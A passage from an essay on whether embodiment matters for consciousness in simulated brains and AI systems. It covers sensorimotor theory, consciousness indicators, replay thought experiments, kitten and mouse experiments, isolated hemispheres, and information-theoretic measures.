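O'Regan and Noë set a low standard for mastery, and by that standard even a thermostat probably has a little. Their example is a missile that tracks an aeroplane. When the missile turns left, the target moves to the right in its sights, and the guidance system has to adapt to such changes. They write that the system has "mastery over" the relevant contingencies, and the quotation marks are theirs. They add that mastery depends on what the system is for, since a missile converted into a fairground ride would need different responses. They concede that even a broken guidance system has a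 kind of ineffectual mastery.

Their example of the scrambled cables suggests a stricter test, which is whether a system can recover when its connections are changed. If an electrician connected the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it would switch on the cooling whenever the room was cold and never correct itself. The engineers with the scrambled panel would notice the pattern and change what they did. A system that can recover has learned the contingencies itself, while a thermostat's contingencies exist only in its design.

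None of the cortical models with bodies would clearly pass. The small reaching network of Dura-Bernal and colleagues comes closest, because it learned by trial and error which muscle commands brought the hand nearer to the target. If someone swapped two of its muscles, it could presumably learn again, but only if the experimenters restarted the training and the reward signal. It also learned a direct mapping from postures to commands, and nothing in the experiment indicates that it could predict the feedback from its muscles after a movement.

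The lever-pushing mouse of Kuniyoshi and colleagues has one ingredient of such anticipation, because its cerebellum receives a copy of the motor command. But if someone reversed the lever, the cerebellum could only make the wrong movement larger. The cortex of the simulated foetus learned regularities in its sensory input but had no influence on the muscles.

### A robot that learned its own contingencies

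Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel, of the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, tried to build the theory into a controller. In their 2011 model, a contingency is the probability of a sensor reading given a recent sequence of actions and readings. The controller estimates these probabilities by recording how often each reading follows each sequence, and so learns what each action is likely to lead to.

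Suppose that a robot can push objects and has a sensor for distance. If it pushes a ball, the distance usually increases, because the ball rolls away. If it pushes a wall, the distance stays the same. After enough pushes, the controller might hold these probabilities:

P(distance increases | push, ball) = 0.9
P(distance increases | push, wall) = 0.05

Before the push, the two objects might produce the same reading. The robot can tell them apart only by acting, and for the robot, the difference between them is in the effects of its actions.

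Maye and Engel tested the model in a simulated agent, which came to follow an object, and then on a real robot that had to perceive objects. In later work they used the learned probabilities to choose actions by looking several steps ahead. They expressed the model in probabilities but thought that neurons could implement it.

This robot meets the requirement of mastery much better than the embodied cortical models do, because it learned the effects of its own actions and used what it learned. With planning added, it has a simple version of what O'Regan and Noë require for awareness. They could accept that such a robot has a very limited kind of awareness, or they could say that thought and planning mean something richer than looking a few steps ahead in a table. They do not specify how rich, although they do say that awareness comes in degrees. Either way, the robot has a body and a sensorimotor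 loop, as a person does, so what separates the two must be something else.

### Agency and embodiment as indicators

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned ideas like these into a checklist in 2023, and *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents the method again. They derive indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and use them to adjust their estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious. A system with more indicators is a better candidate, but they do not claim that any set of indicators guarantees consciousness.

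Two of the indicators concern agency and embodiment. A system has agency if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs to pursue goals, and it counts for more if the system can balance competing goals. An animal that is both hungry and cold, for example, has to decide which need to meet first. This definition adds conditions to a much looser one, under which anything that senses and acts is an agent. The system's outputs must affect its later inputs, it must pursue a goal, and it must have learned to produce outputs that help it reach that goal. A thermostat meets the first condition and arguably the second, but it doesn't learn.

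A system is embodied if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some regular effects, and uses this model in perception or control. Programs that play Go model what may follow from each move, but they use the model to plan, and their next input also depends on the opponent's choices. Moving a body affects input more directly, as when turning the head shifts the whole view. The group describes two uses of a model that are typical of systems with bodies.

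The first is distinguishing changes the system caused from changes something else caused. If a robot turns its camera ten degrees to the left, everything in view should move ten degrees to the right. If one object moves fifteen degrees, the object itself must have moved the extra five. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that keeping track of how perception depends on action is part of having a point of view, and the group relies on her account.

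The second is controlling limbs while they move. Sensory signals arrive late, so a controller does better if it combines them with a prediction of where the limb should be. Engineers often use a rule of this form:

estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the sensor. If the model predicts that a hand is at 10 centimetres, the sensor reads 12 and K is 0.25, the estimate is 10.5. A large gap between prediction and reading probably means that something has interfered with the movement. A few artificial systems control simple simulated limbs in this way, but Butlin, Long and colleagues found few AI systems that clearly used a model for such purposes.

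The embodiment indicator deliberately refers only to what is inside the system, so it doesn't require the outside world to really respond. The group's working assumption is that consciousness depends on the computations a system performs. Two systems could perform the same computations in different surroundings, so an indicator that mentioned the surroundings would conflict with this assumption. A system controlling a simulated body can therefore count as embodied.

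#### The virtual rodent's verdict

Butlin, Long and colleagues consider the virtual rodent of Merel and colleagues a promising candidate. They accept that its training by reward is sufficient for agency. On embodiment, they note that its network keeps a memory of recent inputs and outputs, so it could in principle compare what it senses with what its movements should have produced.

They were not convinced that it does so. Nothing in the rat's surroundings changed by itself, so the rat did not need to distinguish the effects of its own actions from other changes. It also seemed able to solve its tasks with a stock of fixed movements, such as running and jumping, which may not need continuous correction.

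Other results from Merel and colleagues fit this suspicion. Fast features of the rat's movements, such as joint speeds, were similar across tasks, while the slower organisation of its behaviour differed, as one would expect if it used a shared set of movements for different purposes. The network layers closest to the muscles also did not strongly encode forces or the details of movement. However, the researchers compared the network's activity with what the rat was doing, not with what it was about to sense, so they could have missed a model of the effects of the rat's own actions.

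A stronger test would interfere with the rat, for example by pushing it sideways in mid-gallop or making the maze walls drift while it ran. A rat with a usable model of how its actions affect what it senses should treat a drifting wall differently from a wall that appears to move because the rat has turned its head. The experimenter should also check whether removing the prediction from the network makes the movements worse, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

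The same group's assessments of two other systems suggest that having a physical body matters little under this indicator. The group doubted that PaLM-E, a language model that can direct a real robot, models the effects of its outputs, because its parts learned mostly by imitating text and human control of robots, without experiencing those effects. AdA controls a simple figure in a virtual world and learned partly by predicting later events from earlier actions and observations. The group thought it might be the most likely of the three systems to qualify as embodied.

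| System | Do its outputs change its later input? | Does it learn from the results? | Evidence that it models the effects of its movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | None |
| Kuniyoshi and colleagues' lever-pushing mouse | Yes | In the cerebellum only | None |
| Dura-Bernal and colleagues' reaching network | Yes | Yes, during training | None |
| Yamada and colleagues' foetal cortex | No path described | It learns from input, not from its own actions | None |
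| Merel and colleagues' virtual rodent | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not shown |
| Maye and Engel's robot | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |

Such a test would be harder for a detailed cortical simulation to pass than for a trained network, because the anatomy limits what the simulation's builders can adjust. It would also be more informative, since the cortex may use its layers for this sort of comparison.

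### How much is there to sense?

A system may master its contingencies and still have very few of them. In 2023 the neuroscientists Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and Mac Shine raised a related objection to the idea that large language models may soon be conscious. They used the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, which means the part of an animal's surroundings that it can detect and that matters to it. An animal's Umwelt includes smells, textures, temperatures and the state of its own body. A language model receives text converted into numbers, which they consider a very poor input by comparison.

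They were criticizing language models, but their objection also applies to many embodied cortical models. In Kuniyoshi and colleagues' experiment, the body sends the cortex two muscle lengths at each exchange, or 20 numbers per simulated second. The reaching network, with four muscle groups and more frequent exchanges, receives 400 per second. Neither model has visual input, and the weight of the arm or contact with the lever can affect the cortex only by changing muscle length.

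The virtual rodent receives much more sensory input, since a single image from its camera contains 12,288 numbers. The simulated foetus also receives fairly rich input from its skin and muscles, although its cortex cannot explore by moving.

On the sensorimotor theory, what matters is how many different ways the input can change with movement. Counting the numbers in the input is only a rough guide to this, since a camera pointed at static noise would deliver plenty of numbers but no contingencies. Pushing and pulling a lever provides one contingency, in which one muscle shortens while the other lengthens. If such a loop did support experience, the experience would presumably be about as simple. A larger image would not answer Aru, Larkum and Shine's deeper objection, which concerns how living things depend on their own actions.

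### Replaying the input

A computer makes it possible to test the importance of the loop in a way that no one could manage with an animal. Write s(t) for the complete state of a simulated brain at step t, including every voltage, every synaptic strength and the state of the program that generates its random noise. Write x(t) for the input from the body. The simulation then follows a fixed rule:

s(t + 1) = F(s(t), x(t))

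In the live run, each new input depends partly on the brain's last command, through its effect on the body. The experimenter records all the inputs, resets the brain to its original state s(0), disconnects the body and feeds in the recording. The state and the first input are the same as before, so the rule gives the same s(1). The recording then supplies the same x(1), so s(2) is also the same, and so on to the end. Every neuron fires at the same times as in the live run, and the model sends the same commands, although they no longer move anything.

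This could be done with an existing model. Kuniyoshi and colleagues report that their simulations give the same results whenever they start from the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of "random" noise. A recording of the ten seconds in which the cerebellum learned would need only a hundred entries, one for each exchange, with each entry containing the muscle signals and the gain value sent to the cerebellum. Given this recording, the simulated brain would make the same changes to its synapses and send larger and larger commands to a limb that was no longer there. The one practical complication is that computers working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which can slightly change the result through rounding, so the software must keep the order fixed.

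The difference appears only if something departs from the recording. As the light-seeking robot turns towards the lamp, its sensors might read 8 and 4, then 7 and 5, then 6 and 6. Replaying these readings produces the same wheel speeds. If someone briefly speeds up one wheel after the second pair of readings, a live robot swings off course and its next readings change, so it can correct itself. The replayed robot still receives 6 and 6, because those are the next readings in the file.

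If experience depends only on what happens inside the brain model, the model must have the same experience in the live and replayed runs, or none in either. Anyone who thinks the two runs differ in experience has to point to something outside the neurons' activity, such as what would have happened if the model had acted differently, or the fact that the body produced the input in the live run.

#### Who has made the argument

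Philosophers have long used recordings and replays to test theories of consciousness. The best-known version for computers is Tim Maudlin's, published in 1989. He imagined a machine called Olympia that goes through the steps of a particular computation by rote, for one input only. It doesn't really compute, because it would make the same movements whatever the input was. Maudlin then attached spare machinery that would take over if the input were different. With these parts, Olympia meets the usual definition of performing the computation, even though the parts never move. If consciousness depends on computation, then whether Olympia is conscious could depend on machinery that does nothing. Maudlin thought this unacceptable and rejected the view that running a computation is enough for consciousness.

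Maudlin's Olympia, on its own, has lost the ability to respond to different inputs. The simulated cortex would still respond differently to a different recording, but during the replay its surroundings no longer respond to it. Someone who thinks a computation requires the ability to respond to different inputs can therefore say that the cortex still performs it.

Butlin, Long and colleagues discuss a case closer to the replay of a body's signals. They consider a system whose surroundings don't respond to it but which, by chance, receives exactly the inputs it would have received if they did. This system might perform the same computations as one with a real loop, which is why they word the embodiment indicator as they do. A replay supplies such inputs deliberately.

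In 2022 Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum proposed a version for real brains. A device records the activity of a person's neurons during an experience and later forces the same activity on each neuron, so the connections between the neurons no longer affect what they do. They ask whether the person would have the experience again. In the replayed cortical simulation, the internal connections still work normally, so there is more reason to expect that the experience would be the same.

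#### The sensorimotor theorist's reply

On the sensorimotor theory, an experience is something a perceiver does. O'Regan and Noë compare the difference between the senses to the difference between riding a horse and riding a motorcycle, which nobody explains by a special essence of horse riding in the brain. A sensorimotor theorist can say that no exploring takes place in the replay, even if the recorded input happens to fit the simulation's movements perfectly, because the movements don't affect the input.

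Having a conversation depends on someone else being there, while hearing the words does not. The disagreement is about whether experience is more like the conversation or the hearing. According to the sensorimotor theory, it is more like the conversation, but the example gives no independent reason to think so.

The theory's own example of the bottle counts against a difference between the live run and the replay. The hand is still and almost no signals arrive, so the feeling of holding a bottle depends on the nervous system being ready for changes that don't occur. A replayed cortex could be just as ready. If its camera input suddenly shifted in an unusual way, its neurons would respond as they would have in the live run. The replay removes only the link by which moving the hand would actually cause the change. O'Regan and Noë require the animal both to be exploring its environment and to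 be tuned to the rules that govern the result, so a theorist who defends a difference between the runs has to rely on the exploring.

That creates a particular difficulty for simulated bodies. Between exchanges, the cortex of Kuniyoshi and colleagues' mouse works with stored values, as it would in a replay, and only the source of the values differs. A theorist could accept that the source matters, because the values came from the model's last movement, but it is then hard to see why using a file of the same values, saved an hour earlier from the same model's movements, should make the experience disappear. Dreams and paralysis raise a similar problem in people, since experience seems to continue when movement has little or no effect on the input.

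The reply is more convincing over longer periods. A replay ends when the recording does, and any disturbance breaks the match between command and input, whereas a brain with a live loop can keep exploring. The two sides disagree about whether this ability to continue matters to the experience at a given moment. Measuring the spikes can't settle the question, because they are the same in both cases.

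### Kittens, mice and the need for a loop during development

In animals, the live loop between acting and sensing matters for how the brain develops. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with ten pairs of kittens, most of which they kept in the dark outside training. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a cylinder with striped walls, harnessed to a pivoting bar. The other sat in a small basket at the opposite end of the bar. When the first kitten walked or turned, the mechanism moved the basket in the same way, so the two had similar views of the stripes, but only the first could control what it saw by walking.

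After about 30 hours on average, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. They also avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a visible drop beneath one side. The passive kittens did neither, although they could walk and had seen much the same things. They recovered after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so the training had not permanently damaged their sight.

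Attention may explain part of the difference. A kitten carried in a basket past the same stripes every day has little reason to watch them. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that passive kittens with moving toys to look at did learn to avoid the deep side, which suggests that walking may help mainly by keeping an animal interested in what it sees.

Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller obtained more direct evidence from the cortex in 2017. They raised mice in the dark, apart from sessions on a treadmill in virtual reality. The scene moved in step with the mouse's running for one group but independently for the other. They then recorded neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex while the mice ran, and briefly stopped the scene. Many excitatory neurons responded strongly to this mismatch in mice raised with the coupled scene, but the response was much weaker in the other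 group.

Attinger, Wang and Keller suggest that these neurons calculate a difference. In simplified form, the response r is

r = a × running speed − b × visual flow

with r set to zero if the result is negative. Signals related to running excite the cell, and signals about the moving scene inhibit it through a particular class of inhibitory neuron. Suppose that a and b are both 1. A mouse running at 10 centimetres per second past a scene that moves at the same speed produces no response. If the scene stops, r jumps to 10. Experience has to set the two weights so that they cancel. When the scene ignores the running, no pair of weights can do this reliably, and the cortex never learns what to expect.

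This is close to the distinction between self-made and external change that the embodiment indicator is about. It also suggests that, to acquire such a skill, a detailed model of visual cortex would need a signal about the animal's own movement as well as the visual signal, and synapses that can change in response to both. The models of mouse visual cortex that receive only films lack the movement signal, and a model whose synapses never change does not meet the second requirement.

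However, the animal experiments do not settle the replay comparison. The view of Held and Hein's passive kitten depended on another kitten's steps, so its own motor commands did not match what it saw. The running signals of the mice in the uncoupled group did not match the scene either. In a replay of a simulated brain's own run, the commands match the input perfectly, so a learning rule would produce exactly the same synapses as in the live run.

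A simulation could separate the two questions by using three copies of the same brain. The first would control a body. The second would receive the first one's recorded input, with the same starting state and the same noise, so it must end up the same as the first. The third would receive the same recording but with a different starting state and different noise. It would be like the kitten in the basket, because its commands would not match its input. If it learned less than the first, the difference would measure how much the match contributes.

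## Does a live loop matter beyond its effect on the brain?

Both sides in the replay dispute can agree that a body affects experience by affecting the brain. When a person turns their head, different light reaches their eyes, the activity in their visual cortex changes, and they see something new. The two sides disagree about whether the head, the eyes and the turning contribute anything to the experience beyond their effect on the brain. If they don't, a body is useful to a cortical simulation only as a source of realistic input, and any other source of the same input would work as well.

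### Causal and constitutive dependence

The philosopher Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, warns against concluding that something is part of a process just because it drives the process closely. Clark's example is a television picture. Every change in the signal from a distant transmitter changes the picture, and if the transmitter fails, the picture disappears. But the picture consists of lit points on the screen, so it depends constitutively on those points and only causally on the transmitter.

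Suppose someone turns a cup to look at its handle. The hand brings the handle into view, and the visual cortex responds. If experience depends on the body only causally, this neural activity is the whole physical basis of seeing the handle. If the dependence is constitutive, the basis also includes the turning hand and the moving eyes, and perhaps the cup.

Noë defended a constitutive view in his 2004 book *Action in Perception*. In a review the following year, the philosopher Ned Block argued that Noë had mistaken causes of experience for constituents. Block holds what he calls the orthodox view, that the smallest set of conditions sufficient for a perceptual experience lies entirely within the brain. On this view, the right brain state would bring the experience with it however it arose, even in a brain formed by chance from stray particles.

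Some evidence for Noë's view comes from devices that let blind people "see" through the skin. A camera on the head sends its image to a grid of small stimulators on the back or the tongue. At first, users feel only touch. Once they have learned how moving the camera changes the pattern, many report something closer to vision, and they duck when a ball flies at them. Clark accepts that this learning requires a loop between moving and sensing, but he points out that the loop may only have trained the brain, and that the trained brain's activity may then be enough for the experience by itself. The same question applies to the embodied cortical models. Dura-Bernal and colleagues' reaching network needed a loop to learn, but this doesn't mean that the loop is part of whatever the trained network does.

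The neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli and the philosopher Evan Thompson argue in *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010) that nobody working on the biology of consciousness has a criterion for separating what causes consciousness from what is part of it. In a system like the brain, a change in one part quickly affects most of the others, so researchers can't find the part that matters most by studying each part separately.

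One way to look for the boundary is to imagine removing the body while keeping the brain's activity exactly the same, and ask whether the experience would survive. Philosophers usually imagine a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding it the signals a body would have sent.

### What a working vat would need

Cosmelli and Thompson take the vat seriously as an engineering project. They developed the argument further in a second paper, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*. It runs roughly as follows:

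1. A brain needs a blood supply that responds to it. When neurons in one place become more active, the blood flow there has to change, and the oxygen, glucose and salts in the blood must stay within narrow limits. The vat therefore needs vessels, a pump and a recycling system that adjust to each part of the brain.
2. The brain itself has to control these adjustments. Most of its activity comes from within and not from the senses, so an outside operator could not work out in time what it needs. In a living animal, for example, the brain raises the level of glucose in the blood by triggering the release of hormones, and some of these hormones act back on the brain. The vat and the brain would have to regulate each other in the same way.
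3. The signals that replace the senses have to fit the brain's own commands. Whenever the brain orders an eye movement, the equipment must change the signal in every fibre of the optic nerve to match. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Thompson and Cosmelli think that no computer could calculate this fast enough or store every possible sequence in advance. The practical solution is to give the brain real sense organs and muscles that it controls.
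4. A vat with all these features keeps itself going, and it senses and acts under the brain's control. That makes it a body, although it need not consist of flesh.

They conclude that researchers should assume, until someone shows otherwise, that any vat that can keep a brain working normally would be a substitute body. The biological basis of consciousness would then be an organism rather than a brain.

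They are mainly concerned with why a creature is conscious at all. Experiments that link an experience of a face or a colour to particular cortical activity use people who are already awake and aware, so they don't explain why those people are conscious. That background state depends heavily on structures below the cortex that also regulate the body.

The engineering part of the argument is convincing, but the conclusion about consciousness needs more support. A patient on a heart–lung machine depends on equipment that must respond to the body's needs, but this doesn't make the machine part of the patient's experience. Cosmelli and Thompson reply that the brain and what sustains it can't be separated even in principle, because any change in the neurons immediately changes blood flow and chemistry. But two things can always change together without both being part of the experience. Active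 neurons also warm the tissue around them, and few people would say that the warmth is part of the experience of seeing red.

Thompson and Cosmelli allow that two creatures with identical neural activity might always have identical experiences, even if no brain could reach that activity without a body. But they deny that neuroscience could explain consciousness while leaving the body out. Replay compares two runs with identical neural activity, so this part of their argument doesn't decide whether the experience would be the same in both.

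### Unplugging a simulated brain

Thompson and Cosmelli's argument also depends on facts about living brains that don't hold for simulated ones. They borrow the idea of "unplugging" from Susan Hurley, whose work on points of view also influenced the embodiment indicator. An unplugging thought experiment works only if someone could disconnect the brain from its body and connect it to something else without changing the brain. They think nobody could, partly because a brain is extremely sensitive to small differences. Random noise in the tissue would soon make the activity of two brains diverge, even if they had the same input.

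A simulation can avoid this because the experimenter also controls the noise. The experimenter also does not need to prepare for every movement the model might make, because a replay needs only the inputs from the live run. Replacing the body with a recording of those inputs therefore does for a simulated brain what Thompson and Cosmelli consider impossible in practice for a living one. This makes simulated brains an unusually clear test case for the causal view.

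Their first premise has no counterpart in a simulation either. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron doesn't need blood or glucose, since its equation returns the voltage to rest without using up anything in the model. A critic could say that blood only ever mattered for keeping cells alive, and that simulations make this clear. Thompson and Cosmelli could say that the simulation leaves out what matters most, because they regard consciousness as part of how an organism regulates its own life. If they are right, the bodies researchers have given cortical models are of little help. A simulated forelimb lets the model push a lever, but nothing in the model depends on the limb for its survival.

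They also have an answer that applies directly to replay. They compare a disembodied brain going through the same internal states as an embodied one to a stomach in a dish going through the motions of digestion. In their view, the stomach isn't digesting and the brain isn't experiencing, because both lack the surroundings that make these activities what they are. The comparison works if experience is like digestion, which by definition involves food. Pain seems different, because a person with pain in a phantom limb is in pain even though the limb is missing.

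### Clark's argument from timing

Clark also thinks that the machinery of consciousness is probably in the head, but he rejects two popular arguments for this view. One is the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. A brain that had lost the area of visual cortex that handles motion could still see things move if the vat did that area's work, but nobody would conclude that the area is irrelevant to seeing motion in ordinary people. A good enough vat could even do the work of every neuron but one. Likewise, if the vat does everything that the body normally does, the thought experiment can't show that the body is unnecessary.

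The other argument is that dreamers have experiences without using their bodies, so no experience needs a body. Clark points out that the same reasoning would lead to the silly conclusion that no experience involves the auditory cortex, because some don't.

Clark thinks the most promising argument that the body is part of an experience, and not only a cause of it, concerns patterns of brain activity that are impossible without the body. Noë suggests that rolling a wine over the tongue may be the only biologically possible way to produce exactly its taste, since the brain might need the moving liquid to take it through the right sequence of states. But Clark thinks the moving liquid could still be only a cause of the experience.

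He uses speed to decide between the two. Some neuroscientists have proposed that conscious experience requires distant groups of neurons to fire together with a precision of about a millisecond. Muscles and limbs have mass, so they respond slowly and smooth out fast signals, much as a wall lets through the bass of a neighbour's music and blocks the treble. If the proposal is right, any process that includes a bodily movement is too slow to take part in this firing, so the body could still drive the brain but could not be part of the machinery of consciousness.

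Thompson and Cosmelli reply that light passes through the eye and reaches the first stages of vision much faster than the brain builds up coordinated activity. This is true, but Clark's point is about the whole loop, which also includes a muscle on the way out. Their stronger objection is that a need for fast synchrony would show that fast brain activity is necessary for perception, not that it is enough. Clark's conclusion also depends on the proposal about synchrony, which neuroscientists have not settled, and he limits it to people as they now are. He adds that a fast enough link between a brain and a machine might one day extend the machinery of experience beyond the head.

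In the existing models, the simulated mice with forelimbs exchange signals with their bodies only every 20 or 100 milliseconds, while their neurons can fire at any moment in between. By Clark's standard, these bodies only drive the simulated cortex. But in a simulation, this timing is largely a choice. A programmer could make the cortex and body exchange signals at every step of the neural simulator and give the limb almost no mass, so that it reacted as fast as a neuron. It would be odd if the limb then became part of the basis of an experience because someone had changed two settings.

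### Dreams, paralysis and isolated hemispheres

Dreams and paralysis are still useful evidence, although Clark is right that they can't settle the general question. *An information integration theory of consciousness* cites both as reasons to think that activity in the motor pathways adds nothing directly to experience. People remain conscious during vivid dreams, although their bodies are almost completely paralysed. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious, although damage to the brainstem often leaves them able to move only their eyes. Damage to the motor areas of the cortex doesn't remove consciousness either.

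Someone with locked-in syndrome usually still sees and hears, and each eye movement changes the view, so a small loop remains. A dreamer's brain still receives signals from the heart and lungs and regulates both. The two cases count against the idea that experience requires large, varied movements at that moment. Because the brain has a body in both cases, they are much weaker evidence about whether it could do without one altogether.

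In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini considered the more extreme case of what they called an "island of awareness", a stream of experience that is not shaped by input from the world or the body and cannot be expressed in behaviour. They asked whether one might exist in a brain kept working outside the skull, in human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, or in a part of the cortex that surgeons have disconnected in a living person.

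The disconnected cortex results from an operation called hemispherotomy, which surgeons use in children with severe epilepsy that drugs can't control. They cut the connections of the diseased part of the cortex, often an entire hemisphere, but leave it in place with its blood supply. The child remains conscious and can often live well with the other hemisphere. The isolated side cannot report anything and, apart from a possible remaining connection for smell, receives nothing from the outside world.

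Two earlier studies scanned such hemispheres and found that activity in distant areas still rose and fell together, as it does in healthy people at rest. One team took this as a possible sign of an island of awareness, but the same patterns can also persist in coma and under general anaesthesia.

Bayne, Seth and Massimini were on the team behind *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), which measured electrical activity instead. The team used recordings from ten children, aged 2 to 11 at the first recording. Surgeons isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large area at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child was recorded while awake, with 19 scalp electrodes, once in the year before surgery and again 7 to 35 months afterwards. After the team excluded all stretches of epileptic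 activity, an average of about seven minutes remained per recording.

They looked for slow waves, which rise and fall about once a second and dominate the cortex in deep sleep. They also measured how quickly the strength of the signal falls from low to high frequencies. In simplified form,

P(f) = c × f^β

where P is the power at frequency f, c is a constant and β is a negative number called the spectral exponent. If β is −1, the power at 10 cycles a second is a tenth of the power at 1 cycle. If β is −3, it is a thousandth. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, but remains close to its waking level in people with locked-in syndrome, so it can help to assess people who can't move.

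After surgery, slow waves became stronger and the exponent became more negative on the isolated side in all ten children. Neither measure changed significantly in the other hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children, recorded awake and during a nap. The connected hemisphere's exponents resembled those of the awake children, while those of the isolated cortex fell between the values for the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep. Nine of the ten isolated cortices had exponents outside the waking range, and the tenth had a lower exponent than all but one of the waking children. This state had lasted almost three years in the child whose second recording came latest.

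The researchers provisionally conclude from these findings that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. Their caution is reasonable, since people woken from deep sleep sometimes report experiences. The isolated cortex was also diseased, and its activity was already slightly slow before surgery. Its state differed somewhat from ordinary sleep, with smaller slow waves and no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus produces in sleep.

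The main problem for the question of embodiment is that the operation cuts the isolated cortex off from the thalamus, the basal ganglia, the other hemisphere and the brainstem, as well as from the senses and muscles. The brainstem sends signals that keep the cortex awake, and slow waves are expected without them. Slow waves also appear in slabs of cortex isolated in animals and in slices of cortex in a dish. So the sleep-like state may reflect the loss of arousal rather than the loss of a body.

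| Case | Signals from the senses | Control of movement | Arousal signals from the brainstem | Evidence about experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid dreaming | Mostly blocked | Almost none | Yes | People report dreams |
| Locked-in syndrome | Usually intact | Eyes only | Yes | People communicate with their eyes |
| Isolated hemisphere | None, except sometimes smell | None | No | Activity like deep sleep |
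| Isolated cortical simulation | Noise or a script | None | Usually none, with noise in their place | None |

The table suggests that arousal matters more than a live loop. In dreams, the cortex has arousal but little useful contact with the outside world, and experience continues. In the isolated hemisphere, the cortex has neither, and the usual signs of consciousness disappear. A better test would need a human cortex cut off from the senses and muscles but still connected to the brainstem and thalamus, which surgeons have no medical reason to create.

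A simulation could more easily separate a live loop from its effect on the brain, because the experimenter decides what to disconnect. Modellers already use noise partly as a replacement for arousal, though they don't describe it that way. Isbister and colleagues' model, for example, was active because they had tuned its noise to make it so. Awake-like activity in a simulated cortex with no body is therefore weak evidence of what a real cortex would do when isolated.

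### A brain with no past

All the people in these cases had lived in a body before they lost part of their contact with the world. A dreamer has spent the day walking about. A person with locked-in syndrome could move for years before the injury. The children in Colombo and colleagues' study had used their brains for at least two years, although epilepsy and early damage had affected how one side developed. Cosmelli and Thompson raise a similar objection to the brain-in-a-vat story, which begins with a fully formed brain and leaves out the evolution and development that gave it its abilities. Muscle twitches during sleep early in life, for example, help match the circuits of the spinal cord to the shape of the body.

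A detailed cortical simulation has never lived in a body. It inherits some traces of such a life, because modellers copy its cell types and connections from real animals. But they usually copy averages over many animals, not the synapses that one animal changed by learning to climb or find food. If dreamers' experiences depend on what their brains have learned, the fact that people can dream is poor evidence that a cortical simulation with no past could have any experience.

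Researchers could train a model in a closed loop and then disconnect it, leaving it with a history of interaction but no live loop. The model would have to stay active on its own, or there would be nothing to study. The reaching network of Dura-Bernal and colleagues would have almost nothing to respond to without its arm. The foetus model of Yamada and colleagues is a better starting point in this respect, because its cortex remained active without any input. However, it would need a way to control the muscles.

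After disconnecting the model from its body, the experimenter could check whether its activity still followed patterns it had learned with the body. It might, for example, pass through the same sequence of states as during a reach, much as a sleeping rat's hippocampus repeats sequences from an earlier run through a maze. The experimenter could also briefly reconnect the body with one muscle reversed, to test whether the model still predicted the usual result of a command. For comparison, an identical model that had never had a body would show what the wiring does without training, and a copy that remained connected would show what the live loop adds from moment to moment.

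If the learned patterns lasted a long time, this would support Clark's view that a loop matters mainly because it trains the brain. If they broke down within seconds, the loop would be doing more than training, at least for that model. Either result would show which of the functions that theorists associate with experience depend on a body, and how long they last without one, but not whether the model had experiences.

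### Measuring what a loop does inside a network

Some researchers have tried to put numbers on what a body contributes. In 2006 Max Lungarella and Olaf Sporns studied real and simulated robots and measured how information flowed between their sensors, simulated neural units and motors. They used a quantity called transfer entropy, which is the amount by which knowing one signal improves a prediction of another. From a motor command M to a sensor reading S, it is

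T = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, M)

where S′ is the next sensor reading. H(S′ | S) is the remaining uncertainty about S′, in bits, when only the current reading is known, and H(S′ | S, M) is the uncertainty when the command is known too. Suppose that a camera turns left or right at random, and that each turn leads to a different view. Without the command, the next view could equally well be either of two, which is one bit of uncertainty. With the command there is none. T is therefore one bit. If the motor had no effect on the camera, T would be zero.

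Lungarella and Sporns found that information flowed in both directions between sensors and motors, and that learning and body shape both changed the flow. This is good evidence that acting on the world gives a network more orderly input than passively receiving signals would.

However, transfer entropy is calculated from recordings, so it would be the same for a live run and an exact replay of it. In the replay, the command no longer moves the camera but still matches the next view every time, so T is still one bit. T would fall only if the input were replayed from a different run. The measure can therefore show whether a network's actions match its input, but not whether they cause it.

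In 2011 Jeffrey Edlund, Giulio Tononi and their colleagues reported on simulated creatures that evolved to find their way through a maze of walls, each with one doorway. Each doorway gave a hint about where the next one was, and the creatures had to remember it briefly. Over thousands of generations, a program copied the more successful creatures with random changes to their tiny networks. As the creatures got better at the task, their networks scored higher on several measures of integrated information, which is roughly how much a network does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately.

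In 2014 Larissa Albantakis and colleagues evolved networks with two sensors, four internal units and two motors to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Integrated information rose as the networks adapted, and it rose more in harder versions of the task, especially when a network had to remember a sequence of sensor readings to tell the blocks apart.

Even if integrated information measures the level of consciousness, these results don't show that a body in a rich world raises that level. Evolution selected the networks for success at a task, and with so few units, sharing them between several jobs was probably the easiest way to succeed. A larger network could do the same task by passing signals forward only, with almost no integration. A 2013 follow-up study of the maze found that the minimum integrated information rose with success, but equally successful networks could have very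 different amounts of it. Once a network has evolved, its connections remain when someone removes the sensors and motors, so the structure can exist without the loop that helped to produce it.

### Why integrated information theory looks only inside

Integrated information theory would predict this indirect role. Tononi, the neuroscientist who devised the theory, proposes that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a single whole. The 2004 calculation divides a system in two, sets one part to random states, and measures how much the other part's response reveals about those states. It then does the same in the other direction and adds the results. The system's score depends on the division across which the two parts affect each other least.

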